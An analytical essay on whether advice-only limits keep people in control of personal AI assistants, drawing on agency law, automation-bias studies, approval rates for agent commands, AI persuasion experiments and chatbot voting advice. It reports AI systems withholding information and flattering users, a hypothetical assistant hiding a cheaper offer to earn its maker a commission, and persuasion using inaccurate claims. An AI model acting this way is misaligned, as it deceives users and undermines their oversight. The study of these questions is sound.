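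Checking a routine reply takes her a minute, which is worth 33 cents. If 2 per cent of these replies contain a mistake that would cost her €10, and she would catch half of the mistakes, checking saves 10 cents per reply on average, so she should let the AI send them unchecked. But suppose that checking a reply to a settlement offer takes half an hour, worth €10, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of a €3,000 mistake, which she would catch half the time. Checking then saves €75 on average. She should therefore have different rules for different kinds of correspondence, and her instruction to forward anything from a lawyer makes sense.

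**The repair levy.** Suppose a wrong decision about the roof would cost each of the 41 households €1,500. There is one chance in five that Ana's AI would vote the wrong way, and if she spent two hours on the surveyor's report, she would correct this nine times in ten. Her vote matters only if the other 40 households split evenly, which happens about one time in eight if each is equally likely to vote yes or no. Checking then saves her

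0.2 × 0.9 × 0.125 × €1,500 = about €34,

which is less than the €40 that two hours cost her. But a wrong decision costs the whole cooperative €61,500, so checking saves all the households together about €1,384. Ana has a reason to let the AI vote unchecked, and her neighbours have a much stronger reason to want her to read the report.

This calculation assumes that everyone would be better off with the same decision. If the households disagree about how to spend money, an error in Ana's vote helps some and hurts others, so the cooperative can't just add up the losses. The rule also doesn't consider whether an AI has the right to vote. And it is only as reliable as Ana's estimate of the AI's error rate, which is probably least accurate for unusual acts, where mistakes may do the most harm.

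### Why it is hard to discipline an AI

A person who delegates to a human without watching every act can protect herself by paying for good results, inspecting some of the work, and dismissing or suing an agent who cheats her. Kolt argues that these methods work poorly on AI agents, although the underlying problems are old.

One of these problems is unequal information. Before Ana lets a general-purpose assistant choose her energy contracts, she can't easily tell whether it is good at choosing them. Afterwards, she might have to repeat the search to find out whether it chose well. The law requires a human agent to volunteer facts that matter to the principal. Kolt sees the appeal of requiring the same of an AI, but researchers still can't reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. He also cites research in which AI systems strategically withheld information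 or flattered their users.

Discretion is also hard to avoid. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which website, what to sell or how to advertise. A human agent would sometimes have to ask what the principal meant. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often. But answering each question takes some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating.

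Agency law handles much of this with the duty of loyalty. A human agent may not profit from the principal's transactions, support the other side, compete with her, or use her confidential information for other purposes, so the principal doesn't have to forbid every possible betrayal in advance. An AI may have no interests of its own, but Kolt points out that private companies build the most advanced agents for profit, and that these agents don't by default show users the "single-minded loyalty" that the law requires of a human agent. Such an agent might, for example, use what it learns from Ana's letters for marketing.

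Paying an AI agent for results doesn't help the way a commission might with a lazy human broker, because software isn't motivated by money by default. Many of an AI's failures also come from incompetence, such as misreading a price table, which a bonus can't fix.

Monitoring has other weaknesses. An AI may act too fast and too often for a person to follow, and its work may be hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the basic difficulty that people must supervise systems designed to outperform them. A second AI could monitor the first, but it may have the same faults, and its failures could do more damage if people rely on it. Even when monitoring finds a problem, someone still has to correct it.

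These weaknesses limit advice as well as delegation. When Ana approves a recommendation, she is monitoring the AI one act at a time, and if she can't judge its work, she is unlikely to catch an error. Under the checking rule, that makes her check worth less, however large the possible loss. So Kolt's argument doesn't by itself show that she should keep the final decision, and it better supports limits that work without her attention.

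### Limits that software can enforce

Desai and Riedl (2026) propose such limits in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and ask what engineering can do about each, rather than applying the law directly to software.

Much of their answer depends on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A switching website's API could reject any contract longer than 12 months, much as Ana's bank can block a large payment. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper column about an AI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A price limit at the shop's end could have stopped that order without anyone supervising or punishing the software.

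Such limits can also make delegation better than advice. When the AI aims six months too long, its advice is useless, and full delegation gives an average loss of 0.090, compared with 0.083 if Ana decides alone. Suppose Ana delegates but the switching website rejects any contract over 14 months. If the best length is eight months or less, the AI still picks a contract six months too long. If the best length is between eight and 20 months, it picks 14, the middle of that range. The average loss falls to 0.054. A limited mandate can therefore be useful even when the AI's advice isn't, although Ana has to know roughly how large the bias is to set the limit well.

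An API can enforce only conditions that a computer can test, such as a price, a date or the name of a payee. It can easily enforce "no contract above €90 a month", but not "the best contract for Ana". An assistant can stay within every such limit and still buy the more expensive of two acceptable products because the assistant's maker has a deal with the seller.

Desai and Riedl recognise this gap. They find that computer science currently lacks the duty of loyalty and the rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include them in value alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour. They also want AI agents to explain themselves both before and after they act, so that users can prevent mistakes or know when and how to reverse them. But training a model to be loyal only makes it tend to be loyal, and Ana can't verify that tendency as she can verify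 a price limit.

The two articles conflict less than they seem to. Desai and Riedl are convincing about authority, because a server can stop an AI from exceeding its authority more reliably than a lawsuit can stop a person from doing so. Kolt's worries are strongest about choices within that authority, where the AI breaks no technical limit and Ana may never learn that a better choice existed.

### When the supplier profits from the choice

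Suppose one supplier offers Ana electricity at €82 a month and pays the company behind her AI a €10 commission. A second supplier charges €86 a month and pays a €60 commission. The second contract costs Ana €48 more over a year and earns the company €50 more. The AI recommends the second contract and shows it beside three more expensive offers, leaving out the cheaper one, and Ana confirms. Limiting the AI to advice has made no difference, because it chose which offers she compared.

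Making the company disclose its commissions would warn Ana to look elsewhere, but it wouldn't necessarily make the recommendation more informative. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the decision-maker knows the adviser's bias exactly, and the adviser still withholds information. To judge the recommendation, Ana also needs to see the €82 offer.

Kolt discusses stronger duties, such as requiring an AI to tell its user about facts that might create a conflict of interest and to keep her information confidential when disclosure would harm her. Regulators could also presume that an AI is disloyal unless it can justify its choice. The company would then have to explain how an €86 contract serves Ana better than an €82 one. It might have a good reason, such as a lower exit fee, which Ana or a regulator could check.

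Equal commissions would help too. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller earns the same from either of two products. The seller can credibly tell a customer which one suits her better, because lying brings no gain. The chance that she buys something rises from one half to two thirds, and both sides benefit. If one product pays more, the seller loses this reason to be honest, and Wolitzky warns that even a small preference for one product might undo the result. But equal commissions still give the company an interest in Ana switching supplier when she should stay.

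Ana could avoid commissions by paying for a subscription to the AI herself, but that wouldn't remove every conflict of interest. Kolt imagines a customer's AI negotiating a price with a seller's AI when the same company developed and runs both. If Ana's electricity supplier used an AI from the same company as hers, and paid far more than she does, she would have reason to wonder how hard her AI had bargained.

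A ban on payments from suppliers would protect Ana whether her AI advises her or signs for her. A rule that only stops the AI from signing would still let the company earn €60 each time she accepts the more expensive contract.

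## Does an advice-only limit leave the person in charge?

Ana can confirm every contract herself and still end up with whichever one her AI ranked first. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An advice-only limit guarantees only that Ana keeps formal authority. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A manager who has read none of the proposals can do little except approve what her subordinate suggests, so in practice the subordinate controls the department's decisions.

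Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that affect a subordinate's real authority. A personal AI can easily produce both. Ana may come home to 40 recommendations, one of them about a tariff that expires at midnight. Giving a subordinate more real authority has the benefit of encouraging initiative, but someone who picks an advice-only assistant presumably wants to keep control.

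Suppose Ana accepts all 300 recommendations that her AI makes in a year. She may have read each one and agreed, or she may have stopped reading in February. Her acceptance rate is the same either way, and if the AI is good it ought to be high. It is more useful to ask whether she rejects bad advice more often than good advice:

control = P(she rejects it, if the advice is bad) − P(she rejects it, if the advice is good).

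If she accepts every recommendation, the result is zero. It is also zero if she rejects one in five at random, although she would look more independent.

### What people do with wrong advice

To measure this, researchers need cases in which they know the AI is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants accepted the AI's incorrect answers 80 per cent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. Checking a recommendation that rests on a surveyor's report would take Ana much longer than checking the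 price of the ball, which takes only a little arithmetic.

Software developers face a similar choice many times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. To test that, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the program and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

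Anthropic had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had no files of their own to lose. People would probably do better with their own work at risk, but they would have to do several times better for the approvals to give them much control. Ordinary users refuse 3 per cent of all requests. Comparing that with the testers' 13.6 per cent gives a score of about 0.1 on the measure above, though the two figures come from different groups of people.

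Doctors have more training and more at stake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Language models can also both help and mislead doctors, according to the 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

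Other medical studies found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined tissue samples with and without an AI. Their accuracy got worse after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted the AI's mistake. The AI was wrong in 120 observations, so about a tenth of its mistakes made a diagnosis worse in this way. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They were barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help.

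The lung pathologists could examine the evidence and knew how to read it, which fits Aghion and Tirole's emphasis on information. But the experienced radiologists could see the mammograms too, so expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Ana knows her own wishes well but knows little about roofs or energy contracts. She is likely to notice if her AI drafts a rude letter to her aunt, but much less likely to if it misjudges how long a roof membrane will last.

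In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He thought the policies therefore make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms, and that the person overseeing the algorithm may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for its failures. Later experiments support his pessimism about wrong advice that looks credible, but the lung study suggests that oversight can work when skilled people examine the evidence themselves. Green wanted agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it. A cooperative could easily do this by adding a few false recommendations to a trial and counting how many its members reject.

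### Advice that changes the user's mind

Careful checking won't protect Ana if her AI has changed what she thinks, because she will then sincerely agree with its recommendation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how far AI systems and human persuaders can move people's opinions. (The preprint first appeared in June as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.) Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table shows how much further their views moved than those of people who chatted about a non-political topic.

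| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
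| AI limited to human speed and message length | None | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | None | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it supplied. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart. In a separate experiment, participants could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

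When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. But Ana's AI talks to her every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make such an effect last.

These systems also had instructions to persuade, which an honest personal AI would not have. But an advice-only limit does not stop a company from adding such instructions, because it restricts what the AI can do and not what the AI tries to make Ana believe.

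In experiments, chatbots had smaller but still substantial effects on voters' views of candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and co-authors, 2025), cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested chatbots before elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. A four-point shift wouldn't change most people's vote, but it could decide the vote of someone who was nearly undecided.

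### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some voters ask a chatbot which party to choose. *Polistemics* (2026) cites research finding that up to 13 per cent of eligible British voters used conversational AI during the 2024 general election.

Eight days before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports the authority's comparison of four well-known chatbots with two established online voting tools. In more than 56 per cent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80 per cent. Other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when the user's views matched theirs exactly.

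According to Parodi and Sterling (2025), in *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, polls put the two favoured parties at 20 and 16 per cent. Comparing the chatbots' advice with the polls gives only a rough guide, because the test cases may not have resembled the electorate. The chatbots' failures when the right answer was known are stronger evidence. The authority did not name the chatbots, and the companies behind them have since released newer models.

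Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, ran a larger test with a more recent model. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The model saw each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, and how important each issue was to them, but nothing about their age or education. The researchers asked for recommendations based only on the issues, but by their own description the files they uploaded also listed the party each person had voted for, which could have influenced the model. The researchers compared its recommendations with those of a simple formula, similar to the ones that voting tools use:

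distance to a party = sum over issues of (importance × gap between voter and party).

If a voter is at 9 on an 11-point immigration scale and a party is at 6, the gap is 3. If the issue has the highest importance, 5, it adds 15 to the distance between them. The parties' positions come from experts' ratings. The recommended party is the one with the smallest total distance.

Gemini and the formula agreed for nearly 70 per cent of voters. For just over half of voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views than the party they had voted for, and for about 12 per cent it was further away. The gain was 32 per cent larger for the least educated voters than for the most educated, and 43 per cent larger for those least interested in politics than for the most interested. Traditional voting tools tend to attract young, educated people who already follow politics, so a chatbot may help the people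 those tools miss. But three issues leave out much of what people vote on, such as whether they trust a party's leader.

The errors favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 per cent of the sample. The formula recommended the party to about 19 per cent, and 15 per cent had voted for it. Gemini hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza can't tell whether this comes from the training data, where the model places the parties politically, or something else.

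An AI that can only give advice can therefore still change many votes. If a tenth of German voters followed Gemini's recommendations instead of the formula's, the AfD's national share would be about one percentage point higher. In the 2025 election, the BSW missed the 5 per cent threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes, so an AI adviser that recommended it even slightly less often could have affected whether it got in.

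The Dutch authority wants companies to stop their chatbots from giving any voting advice, which goes further than an advice-only limit. Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI similarly instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested would usually recommend a party when pressed. An effective ban would take the advice away from uninterested and less educated voters, who seemed to gain the most from it.

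### Which remedies work

Asking the AI to explain its advice often fails to protect people from its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and co-authors in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. An explanation from the system that made the mistake may just make the mistake sound more reasonable.

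Deciding before seeing the advice looks more promising. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's estimate. The important threshold was 25 per cent. In 560 assessments, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of that threshold only 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

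So the pathologists mostly kept their first judgements, although switching did slightly more harm than good. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised trial with results more favourable to advice. Doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Ana could write down her view on the roof before she opens the recommendation. This takes little time, and if she then changes her mind, she can at least see that the AI's advice changed it.

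Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave them out. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

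Showing Ana the strongest opposing case is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, two sentences against the levy won't balance two pages in favour. The opposing case would have to be about as long, and preferably come from a different model. The Next Web describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas debate and vote on a user's life choices, but if a single model plays all five, they may share its slant.

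Keeping recommendations short can reduce an AI's influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points, about 30 per cent. Labelling messages as AI-generated would be easier, but they cite research which found that labels did not make such messages less persuasive.

Asking for fewer approvals should also help, since Anthropic's testers became less careful as the number of requests grew, though even early in a session they caught only about one dangerous command in six. The company's users refuse only 3 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People reject plans for reasons of taste as well as to prevent mistakes, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they notice more errors. Still, Ana might do better to review one plan for the month's correspondence than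 to approve 60 separate letters.

Keeping records can make people more careful if they know someone will ask about those records. In a simulated flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or accuracy. For Ana, a useful record would include her first view, the AI's recommendation, what she did, and how it turned out.

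Her own records probably won't reveal a slant, though. A German advised to vote AfD can't tell whether a neighbour with similar views would have got different advice. Atkinson and Saproza needed thousands of profiles to see the pattern. The cooperative could collect its members' recommendations, or let an outsider test the assistant with invented cases, which wouldn't expose anyone's opinions.

### What the limit costs its users

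All of these remedies take time. If Ana spends three minutes on each of 40 recommendations a week, she spends more than 100 hours a year on them. In a trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. The extra time may be worthwhile for a patient's treatment but not for Ana's electricity bill. As Dessein showed, advice can also lead to a worse decision than delegation even when the person uses it perfectly.

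Someone who finds the requests tiresome can often switch them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command. The limit can therefore lead to broader delegation than users would have chosen at first. If Ana had given her AI a mandate for routine letters in January, she might not have given it permission for everything in March.

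People who leave the limit on may miss votes, as Ana did on the plane. This affects some people more than others. A retired accountant in the cooperative can spend a morning on the roof contract, while a nurse on night shifts may have ten minutes. The pensioner on the third floor may not see well enough to read the attachments.

The limit also protects these people less when they do take part. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most among the least experienced radiologists, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. All 41 households have the same formal authority over their votes, but the accountant can question the AI's figures, while the nurse may have to trust them. Richer members could also pay a person to check the figures, while the others would have to decide whether to approve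 a vote based only on what the AI had told them.

Most of these people may still want the final decision, since nearly half of the respondents to the Collective Intelligence Project's survey preferred an AI that helps them understand while they decide. But they might not want to make every decision, and a rule that makes Ana decide on all 40 recommendations she gets each week leaves her less attention for the two or three she cares about.

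### What an imperfect check can still do

A defender of the limit can accept all this evidence and reply that a person who usually agrees can still refuse. Ana may ignore her AI for 11 months and then stop it from settling a legal claim. If the decision is hers by default, she doesn't have to discover the problem and revoke a mandate before the AI acts. She can also wait, and meanwhile a neighbour may ring her about the surveyor's report, or a persuasive conversation may lose some of its effect.

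Anthropic's figures make this reply look weak for dangerous commands. Human testers caught only six of the 116 that the automated check missed. But a program can recognise a command that deletes a database much more easily than it can recognise a vote that Ana would regret. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

In a collective vote, even a few people rejecting an assistant's advice can change the result. Suppose 24 of the cooperative's 41 households use the same assistant, which wrongly favours an overpriced roofer, and the other 17 oppose him. If the assistant casts its users' votes, he wins by 24 to 17. If it only advises them, and they accept wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, as people did with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, about 19 will vote for him and five against. He then loses by 22 to 19.

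If all 41 households use that assistant, about eight will refuse its advice and 33 will follow it. The roofer then gets the contract even though every member cast their own vote.
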